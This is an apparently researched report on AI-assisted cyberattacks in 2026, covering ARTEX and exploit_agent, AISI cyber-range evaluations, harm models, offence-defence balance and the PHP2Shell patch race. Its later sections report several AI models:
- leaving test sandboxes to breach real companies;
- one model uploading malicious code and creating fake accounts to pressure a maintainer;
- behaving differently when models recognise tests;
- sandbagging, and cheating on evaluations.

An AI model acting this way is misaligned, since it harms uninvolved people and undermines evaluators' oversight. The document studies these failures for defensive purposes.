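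The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) writes in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the attack on the Commission reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. Investigators found no broad breach of staff data, though the Commission notified some affected people. The Commission knew of no ransom demand.

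The Commission confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, but it did not name the tool or the attackers. POLITICO reported that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified the tool as ARTEX. Vapor Panda was using ARTEX against European governments in the same week, but this is weak evidence of a connection because thousands of people had the tool by then. The Commission has not explained how much the agents did and how much people did.

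### Refrigerators and other doubtful cases

In early November, attackers tampered with the refrigeration systems of dozens of European grocery shops in a single night, and food spoiled as the temperature rose. The attacks also affected French blood banks. Sabin (2026), in *AI gives government hackers a dangerous edge*, reports no clear evidence that the attackers used AI or automation, although commentators soon discussed the attacks alongside ARTEX and Vapor Panda.

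It is not clear that a state was responsible either. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI's cyber division, thought the attack looked like a state pretending to be a criminal group and called Russia a reasonable first suspect. Others suggested Iran, which American investigators already suspected of tampering with freezers on US military bases that summer. A simpler explanation than AI for the attackers' success is that nobody had secured the refrigerators. One security adviser compared the case to that summer's attacks on American water systems, whose weaknesses had drawn little attention until they made the news. The attack is a good reason to worry about easy disruption, but it should not count as an AI attack unless better evidence appears.

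North Korean hackers' record theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October is another borderline case. Sabin's article puts the loss at $6.3 billion, which would make it by far the most expensive incident of the autumn. The analysis firm Chainalysis thinks the thieves used automation to move the money and cover their tracks afterwards, but automation need not involve AI, and this use is different from an AI agent breaking into the exchange.

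The British and Canadian governments have also said that attackers used AI against them. They gave little evidence of what the AI did, so it is impossible to tell whether agents ran the attacks or someone used a chatbot to write an email.

### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026 Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) discusses the system behind the attack, which the analysts call exploit_agent. According to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026), the system watches for patches to widely used software, infers what flaw each patch removes, and attacks computers through that flaw. It uses several agents, which draw on both leading commercial models and models that the attackers run on their own computers.

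Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in the media, entertainment and education sectors. Otto's account does not give the number of victims or estimate the damage. The investigators also found scripts for guessing passwords and for keeping access to compromised websites. One of the scripts removed backdoors left by rival attackers.

Google uses "without a human" to mean that nobody took part in any stage of the intrusion. People still built and started the system, and paid for or stole access to the models. One of the files contains instructions for a user on where to enter the access keys. Once started, exploit_agent ran without direction, as NotPetya did. Unlike NotPetya, it can prepare a new attack each time a software maker publishes a patch.

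Google did not name a group or state. It describes the attackers as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, which is weak evidence, since anyone can write a comment in Russian. Even if the attackers speak Russian, they may not live in Russia or work for its government.

exploit_agent was not the only system of its kind. Google also saw attackers use two other open-source tools, CAIRN and PentAGI, against an American aerospace organisation and targets in Asia. It found a China-linked group building an automated system of its own, probably for spying.

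### What governments have reported

On 3 November 2026, Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. Software makers were then finding far more vulnerabilities than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which is hard to reconcile at first with Horne's warning.

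Both statements may be true. AI-assisted attacks can multiply while the total number of attacks grows more slowly, if attackers who used to work by hand switch to agents. The agency may also have understood only in late November what it had been seeing since September. In either case, "a marked rise" in attacks with AI does not establish how many attacks there would have been without it.

The NCSC's November warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns ARTEX and similar tools. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold in a network for later use. The NCSC believes ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

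Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is more than seven times the earlier daily rate. Observers think many of the breaches involved AI, but the count does not separate those from the rest, so it cannot show how much of the increase AI caused. A single attack can also produce hundreds of reports, because if attackers break into a supplier, its customers may each have to file one.

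The FBI's first alert about ARTEX, issued on 13 November, warned that both criminals and states were using it. On 5 December the FBI widened the warning to AI attack tools in general. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) dates the campaigns to October at the latest and describes a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". The title follows an executive order that told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

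The notice is mainly meant to help defenders recognise an attack. It lists 102 internet addresses linked to the attackers (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The FBI did not identify any victims or culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*) or say how many incidents there were. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American government networks, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools at federal, state and local level. In most of these attacks, people still seem to pick the targets and supervise the agents, so exploit_agent remains an exception.

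### Speed, scale, skill and novelty

The evidence is strongest on speed. In the intrusions CrowdStrike has tracked over 15 years, a person at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour. With ARTEX, the rate could exceed 1,500, according to Adam Meyers, who leads the company's work on attackers. The attack does not necessarily finish proportionally sooner, because an agent can use many commands on guesses that fail.

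Times for whole stages of an attack are more informative. The FBI found that in some intrusions with ARTEX, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which examined several such tools, found that one China-linked group got deep into a network in as little as 15 minutes. These are the fastest cases, and typical ones are presumably slower. Still, security staff who look at alerts the next morning would be too late to prevent access in any of these cases.

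The number of attacks has also grown, though by how much is uncertain. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month had ended. Part of the increase may have come from analysts learning what to look for. ARTEX is easy to count because it sometimes leaves its own name in the records of the networks it attacks, but the figures might miss a tool that leaves fewer traces. Known damage has not yet risen as much as attempts have. No attack in which agents clearly did the breaking in has a published cost close to NotPetya's $10 billion.

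The evidence is weakest on whether AI lets unskilled people carry out serious attacks. Shaun Williams of the security company SentinelOne says that tools like ARTEX let attackers succeed with less skill than ever, and such tools probably help beginners at least a little. But the attackers in the two best-documented spying campaigns were state-linked groups. Vapor Panda had been active since 2021, and the credential thief had already broken into a cloud system before setting up any agents. In these cases, AI helped people who were already capable do more. If many beginners are using AI in attacks, they are probably among the unidentified attackers in the official warnings, but nobody has published enough to judge how skilled those attackers were.

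The attacks have mostly used known methods. According to Alexander Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents used tools a typical attacker could already get. Meyers likewise saw nothing new in Vapor Panda's attacks apart from their speed and scale. The main exception is the zero-day that Google found in May, and exploit_agent is a partial one, because the exploits it writes are new but the flaws they target already have patches.

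The agents are also noisy: they try so many things so quickly that a watchful defender should notice them, although the NCSC warns that later tools may be quieter. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent clumsy attackers. Investigators learned about Vapor Panda's agents because the group left its files exposed, and about the 2025 campaign because the attackers used a model whose developer could monitor them. A careful group running an open-weight model on its own computers would have avoided both mistakes, so its attacks may be missing from the public record.

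## How can researchers measure an AI system's hacking ability and the harm it could do?

Public records of attacks are incomplete and come too late to warn anyone about a new model, so researchers also test AI models before attackers make much use of them. They give a model hacking tasks, or let it attack a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence. In uplift studies, they compare people who have AI with people who do not. Harm models then combine these results with estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they attack and what a successful attack costs.

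### Hacking tasks

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag", usually a short piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. No model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

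Such scores are easy to check, but their meaning depends on the tasks. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, with challenges at four levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an "elite" challenge. GPT-6 Astra is clearly stronger, but both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The labels are therefore a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, which makes the failure of both models at the elite level less reassuring.

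AISI also estimates how long human experts would need for each task, and uses this to calculate the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every 8 months in its November 2025 estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The length would grow almost sixfold in a year at the newer rate, but less than threefold at the older one.

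AISI based the February estimate on attempts limited to 2.5 million tokens. It has since found that raising such limits changes how capable the models appear and how fast they seem to improve. In November 2026, one model typically used 73 million tokens to break into AISI's hardest range, about 29 times the February limit. A test that stops a model early can therefore miss abilities that an attacker with more money could use.

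### Two simulated company networks

Most capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps on many machines. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, also criticises these challenges for poorly representing defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore began building its own cyber ranges.

A test called The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

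A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts are weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The later version also solved a range simulating industrial controls in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence because no earlier model had solved that range.

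AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models had to take administrative control of the research part of the network, and AISI did not tell them how.

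*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the test in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These costs are well below the $1,000 budget that RAND's scale of attackers gives an amateur, though an amateur could not normally get either model without its safeguards.

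The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, rather than only repeating known methods. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be on many real networks, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains:

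- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Automated protection was running on the computers, but no security team or AI system was there to respond to an attack.
- AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the most recent patches.
- A set-up error in a router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers on the outside.

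The router error is the hardest to allow for because it let the models skip a stage, and nobody knows how often they would have got past it. If they had done so only half the time, they would have succeeded in about half the runs instead of all of them. The result still shows that these models can compromise a hardened network once they have a foothold near it. Before April, no model could do that even on The Last Ones' much weaker network.

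### What a range can't show about defended networks

A model can set off every alarm on a range without defenders and face no consequences. A security team on a real network might notice the intruder during those 15 hours and cut it off, but it might also notice only the next morning, or not at all. Zero Energy doesn't measure which is more likely, so its success rate is not an estimate of the chance of breaking into a well-run company.

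Results on Zero Energy could overstate or understate how well an AI system would do against a real company. Zero Energy is small and has no real users, cloud services or forgotten old machines. A real company has more software for an attacker to understand, but also more neglected computers and more employees to deceive. AISI also notes that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could improve the results.

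In April, AISI was planning ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has automated protection but still lacks real-time incident response. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, also call for tests against active defenders. They warn that such tests are far more complex and expensive, and that the outcome depends on the defenders' skill. Evaluators could account for defender skill by having the same defenders face several models and some human attackers, and reporting how soon they detected each one.

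Zero Energy is also no longer much use as a pass-or-fail test, because one model failed every time and two newer ones succeeded in every completed run. The newer models still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job for about 40% of GPT-6 Astra's cost, which matters to an attacker with hundreds of targets.

Evidence from outside a test can help researchers interpret its results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic had restricted access to the model and launched a programme worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's release had caused no catastrophe. GPT-5.5 had also matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The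 Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was a real leap in developing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding vulnerabilities in practice. Reports of new vulnerabilities had risen sharply, but so had spending on the search, and a weaker model with the same budget might have found many of them too. A fair comparison would give several models the same software to search and the same budget.

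### Uplift studies

A model that can break into a network alone is useful to an attacker, but most publicly documented attackers work alongside their AI agents. An uplift study measures how much AI improves people's performance. In the standard design, researchers randomly assign people to do the same tasks with or without AI, then compare the results.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND study with human participants. The participants used the leading chatbots of August 2025 and had eight hours for the harder challenges. They generally struggled, and the uplift from AI was not statistically significant. Even with AI, almost nobody solved the harder challenges, whether or not they had some background in cybersecurity.

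The chatbots may still have helped. A small study can miss a real effect, and it is hard to tell whether one group is better than another when nearly everyone fails the tasks.

The result also became outdated quickly. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available to the public in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only when a process got stuck. The test had no comparison group and no novice participants, so it was not an uplift study. But if an agent can do the whole task from a plain request, a novice who manages to install it gains nearly all of its abilities.

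Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports a larger comparison from a hacking competition called NeuroGrid, where 73% of 120 teams with AI agents finished at least one challenge, against 46% of 958 teams without them. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. The result suggests that AI agents help, but teams chose whether to use them, and those that did may have been better prepared or more motivated to begin with.

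More studies of beginners would probably add little for tasks that agents can already do alone. Studies of skilled attackers would fill a bigger gap, since state-linked groups ran the best-documented campaigns and AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a person. A useful study would recruit professional penetration testers, give half of them agents, and have both groups attack a defended range. It should record whether they got in, how long they took, and whether anyone caught them. The study would also have to be quick, or the models would be out of date before the results appeared.

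### From ability to expected damage

AI developers mostly use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal. AISI said the Zero Energy result supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. Crossing the threshold triggers stronger safeguards. But as Murray and colleagues point out, a threshold does not measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough.

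Murray and colleagues estimate the harm itself, as the average economic damage per year from one type of attack. In simplified form, the calculation is:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Researchers begin by choosing scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and motive. They break each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For a baseline, they then estimate all four inputs in a world with little or no AI, using reports on real attacks, past cases and an expert's review.

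Next, experts consider a hacking benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and estimate what each input would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. They give a best guess and a range. For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates in two rounds and discussed their disagreements in between, which is a version of the Delphi method. For the other eight, language models simulated the experts, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values.

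Finally, a computer randomly draws a value for each input from one expert's ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats the process many times. Pooling the results for all the experts gives a spread of possible damage.

An example with invented numbers shows how the inputs interact. Suppose 50 criminal groups attack mid-sized companies with ransomware, and AI changes each input as follows.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Damage with AI if this input stayed at its old value |
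|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 50 | 60 | $440 million |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 50 | $211 million |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | $330 million |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.2 million | $480 million |

With AI, the groups' yearly attempts rise from 1,000 to 3,000, their successes from 50 to 240, and the damage they cause from $100 million to $528 million. No single input grows by more than a factor of 2.5, but together the increases multiply the damage by more than five.

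The number of attempts affects the damage most in this example. If it had stayed at 20 per group, the damage with AI would be $211 million, a much bigger reduction than holding any other input constant would give. It also adds the most uncertainty if experts disagree about it more than about the other inputs. Suppose their estimates range from 25 to 200 attempts per group with AI, and from 6% to 10% for the chance of success. Varying the number of attempts across that range gives damage between $264 million and $2.1 billion, while varying the chance of success gives only $396 million to $660 million.

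With other numbers, a different input would matter most. In the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, all four inputs contributed and none was the most important throughout. Their experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about chances of success. The language models gave similar answers to the experts on chances of success, but often gave lower estimates of how much AI would increase the quantities. The models' estimates were also expressed with more confidence than the experts', which is a reason not to rely on the models alone where the experts disagreed most.

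Cyber ranges and hacking tasks mainly help researchers estimate an attack's chance of success, and the cost of a run is only weak evidence of how often criminals will attack. To estimate the number of attempts better, researchers would have to watch real attackers. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI models to malicious activity on networks, which would help.

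The benchmark also limits the model, because once AI systems can solve every task in it, a better system cannot change the estimate. Yearly economic damage leaves out much of what makes cyberattacks a risk factor. A stolen AI model or a misunderstanding between nuclear powers might cost very little in the year it happened, so researchers could learn almost nothing about those dangers from a low damage estimate.

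### Tests that reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most used basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details. The incidents are therefore better evidence of weak containment than of exceptional hacking skill.

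Anthropic disclosed four of these incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions in these four cases.

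Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken out in a similar way and reached three companies. An OpenAI agent exploited Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI has said that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved.

AISI had an incident of its own in July, while testing Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

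*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how AISI later replayed the scenario. Mythos 5 did not attack less often when told that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Yet when AISI asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behavior. In separate simulations reported in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

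### Safer tests, and models that recognise them

Evaluators need test environments that a capable model cannot leave. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and AISI. But real attackers have internet access, so a sealed test may underestimate what they could do with the same model. As a compromise, evaluators could copy the websites and services a model needs into the test network, or allow only approved connections, with someone able to stop the run at once.

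Researchers also need to test the set-up they use for evaluations. The router error in Zero Energy and the error that put Anthropic's models online were both mistakes in configuring a complicated network, and the models used both. AISI has used advanced models to look for such mistakes in its own research platform. It has also published a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, the isolated environments where evaluators run them. In October 2026 it reported new security measures for its tests and said it had more work to do.

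Even a secure test can give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested. The model might deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. In Anthropic's incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and continued to treat real companies as part of an exercise. Making tests look more realistic would help with the first problem, but to address the second, developers need models that behave acceptably even when they believe they are in an exercise.

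It may be hard for researchers to hide from a model that it is being tested. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, a sandboxed agent identified the institute by name, despite measures to prevent this, and inferred the identity of one of its operators. When AISI replayed its July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may only behave better during tests.

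Researchers could try to separate these explanations by running many versions of one scenario that differ only in how much they resemble a test. If a model attacks less only in the versions it recognises as tests, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. This method works only if researchers can tell which versions the model recognised, and its output may not show this. AISI has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which matters for hacking tests because a developer might release a model because of a low score.

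Scores can be too high as well. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time by building on what another model had already done to the target. A real attacker might do the same, but in a test this makes the later model look more capable than it is. Evaluators can prevent or catch much of this by resetting the target after every run and reading the record of what the model did. A deliberately low score is harder to catch because the record may look like a real failure.

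## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

In autumn 2026, AI appeared to be helping attackers more than it helped organisations that are slow to install patches. For software that a well-funded team maintains and updates automatically, the advantage was probably moving to defenders. Tests of hacking ability can't show which side benefits more, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and much depends on how quickly each side acts on what it finds.

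### What the balance measures

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or limit the attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed the idea in 1978 to help explain when states go to war. If a technology helps defenders more than attackers, both sides have less reason to attack. An old rule of thumb for land war is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) found that decades of debate have produced no consensus on whether attackers have the advantage on computer networks, though many people believe they do.

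People disagree partly because they measure different things. They might compare what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how much influence a state gains by threatening to attack, or how much trouble people take to stay safe. Having to remember thirty passwords, for example, is a burden of defence even if nobody ever attacks. Even spending is hard to measure, since Lohn has shown that estimates of what an offensive operation costs vary by a factor of about a million.

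The answer also depends on the target, the attacker and the phase of the attack. A bank with security staff on duty all night has a good chance of noticing a noisy AI agent, while a small school has almost no chance. An intelligence agency that already employs skilled hackers mostly gains speed and volume from AI, whereas a beginner might become able to carry out attacks they couldn't before. AI can help both sides about equally in finding flaws, but once a flaw is found, the attacker needs only one working exploit, and the defenders need to test a patch and install it on every machine.

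The attacker and the victims can see the balance differently even in a single campaign. Suppose a group attacks 200 companies and has a 1% chance of breaking into each one, independently of the others. Each company is fairly safe, but the group has an 87% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), which may be all it wants.

### Lohn's lists

Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict from work by Jason Healey, Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. He asked whether better AI would strengthen, weaken or not change each one. He considered five degrees of progress, from AI as it was to AI that breaks what look like hard limits, and three degrees of control over who can use it. This produced 44 expected effects that differ in direction, and Lohn concludes that no single answer covers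 them all.

The advantages Lohn lists for defenders include designing their own networks, being able to watch them, and being able to recover from damage. An attack also takes time, which gives defenders a chance to interrupt it. But attackers choose whom to strike and when. Defenders have to keep services running while they make changes, and they often need several people's approval. Many defenders also rely on the same software, so one flaw can expose them all.

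The attacks of 2026 suggest which of these factors AI has changed. Agents that get deep into a network within minutes or hours have weakened the argument that attacks take time. Defenders still benefit a lot from being able to watch their own networks, because the agents seen so far are noisy. AI has done little to reduce bureaucracy or the need for reliability. A model can write a patch quickly, but a hospital still has to check that the patch won't stop its scanners.

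Lohn calls the assessments preliminary, and the lists are more useful as research questions than as a score. Having nine arguments on each side doesn't show that the sides are evenly matched, since one argument may matter more than the other seventeen.

### Why more searching could help attackers first and defenders later

AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe use simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks to study what happens when both sides invest more. The models suggest that growing investment favours attackers when it starts from a low level and defenders once it is high enough. In an invasion, for example, a small defending army leaves gaps along a long border, but a large enough one can cover all of it.

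A simplified calculation shows how this could work for software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find a share p of them, independently, and every system installs every patch. Attackers can then use the flaws that they have found and the defenders have not:

usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − p)

Consider a program with 100 flaws, where attackers and defenders search independently and defenders fix every flaw they find. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers can use 9 on average. If better tools raise that to 50% for both sides, attackers can use 25, so the tools have helped attackers. At 90%, the number falls back to 9, because defenders have already fixed 81 of the 90 flaws that attackers find.

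This result depends heavily on patching. If only a share q of systems install each patch, attackers can use 100 × p × (1 − q × p) flaws against an average system.

| Share of flaws each side finds | All systems install patches | 70% install them | 50% install them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 33.3 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |

When 70% of systems install patches, more searching for flaws eventually helps defenders, but only a little. When half or fewer install them, more searching always helps attackers, even if defenders find every flaw.

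For software to reach the phase that favours defenders, they would also have to search for flaws at least as hard as attackers do, with models at least as good. New code would have to add flaws more slowly than the searches remove them. It would also help if both sides tended to find the same flaws, since patching a flaw that attackers would never have found doesn't protect anyone.

### The race to patch

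Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes, and systems such as exploit_agent can turn a patch into a working exploit automatically. The harm then depends on how many systems are still unpatched when the exploit is ready.

If half the remaining systems install the patch every h days, the share still exposed after t days is 0.5^(t/h).

| Time for half the remaining systems to install the patch | Exposed if the exploit arrives on day 14 | Exposed if it arrives on day 1 |
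|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 72% | 98% |
| 3 days | 4% | 79% |

When exploits arrive sooner, those who patch quickly lose much more protection than those who patch slowly. Nearly all fast patchers could finish in the two weeks they used to have, but most cannot finish in one day. Slow patchers were already poorly protected, so they are only somewhat worse off.

Fast patching still helps a great deal. When the exploit arrives on day 1, unpatched systems remain exposed for another 43 days on average in the slow group and about 4 days in the fast group. For every 100 systems, attackers get a total of roughly 4,200 days of opportunity in the slow group and 340 in the fast group. Many fast patchers will therefore escape an attacker who needs time to reach each victim. But an attacker who can attack every system on the internet within an hour will not miss many of them, so they would need some protection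 before the patch.

The model assumes that the chance of patching stays the same from day to day, that nobody patches in advance, and that an exploit either works or doesn't exist. None of these assumptions fit the PHP emergency of October 2026 well.

### The PHP emergency

The programming language PHP runs on the servers behind roughly 70% of websites. Two flaws that had been in PHP for more than a decade, which security companies call PHP2Shell, could let a stranger take control of a server. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they stayed unfixed. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers had known about the problem for two years.

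AI changed what people could do with the bugs. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to identify a critical flaw and develop working exploits. They were taking part in an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* acknowledges that another security company, Wiz, found both flaws independently. This is an example of the overlap that would help defenders in the long run. The episode also suggests that programmers should re-examine old bugs they dismissed as harmless, because attackers can do the same.

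OpenAI and its partners then spent two months preparing patches and protections while trying to keep the flaws secret. They gave the largest web hosts a head start, which made sense because a few companies run a large share of the world's websites. Details leaked on 20 October, a day before the patches came out. Krazit thinks the process broke down when it mattered most, while Whittaker thinks the secrecy largely held. Whittaker's view seems closer to the truth, since the secret lasted for most of the two months and the leak also helped some defenders. The security company CrowdSec reports in *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) that it used the leaked details to build a filter that blocked attacks almost four hours before PHP released its own fix.

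Some attackers started even earlier. Amazon saw the first attempts on 17 October (Arghire (2026), *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), four days before the patches. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Independent discovery would mean that the defenders had been only slightly ahead. But many companies had been preparing for weeks by then, so a leak is at least as plausible.

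### Websites offline and exploits that failed

*Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that on 21 October governments and companies took dozens of websites offline while they installed the patches. Security specialists were already using that name for the month's attacks and failures. In Japan, banks and airlines suspended services. Defenders chose these shutdowns, the most visible disruption of the emergency, as a precaution.

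The internet company Cloudflare saw attempts to use the flaws rise from thousands in the ten hours before the announcement to hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said his staff had expected attackers to move much faster.

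The flaws were hard to exploit, and most of the published exploits did not work. CrowdSec cites a count of hundreds of supposed exploits on GitHub, very few of them legitimate. Its own network recorded 1,187 internet addresses trying to exploit the flaws in five days, but half sent only one request, and the known techniques need several. Most of this traffic was probably people testing code they had found. However, Matt Suiche of the security start-up Tolmo said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day, and the security commentator Adrian Sanabria noted that two research firms apparently had working exploits they had not released.

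GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) gives the best public ratio of attempts to successes. By 28 October, GreyNoise's decoy servers, which record attacks, had logged 209,276 attempts and two successes. Both successes came from one address and were against decoys that GreyNoise had left vulnerable. The number of attempts is therefore a very poor guide to the danger.

By then, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) had reported that hackers linked to China used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected with the US government. If this is right, the known intrusions were few but serious, and a capable group succeeded where hundreds of people with broken code had failed. Two days before that report, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had added the flaws to its list of those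 that attackers were using and given civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix them.

### How well the patching model fits

There was no wave of break-ins, even though attackers were active before day 0, when nearly every ordinary website was still exposed. The simple model would have predicted a disaster because it gives only the number of exposed systems. The harm also depends on how many attackers have a reliable exploit, and most still had none after a week.

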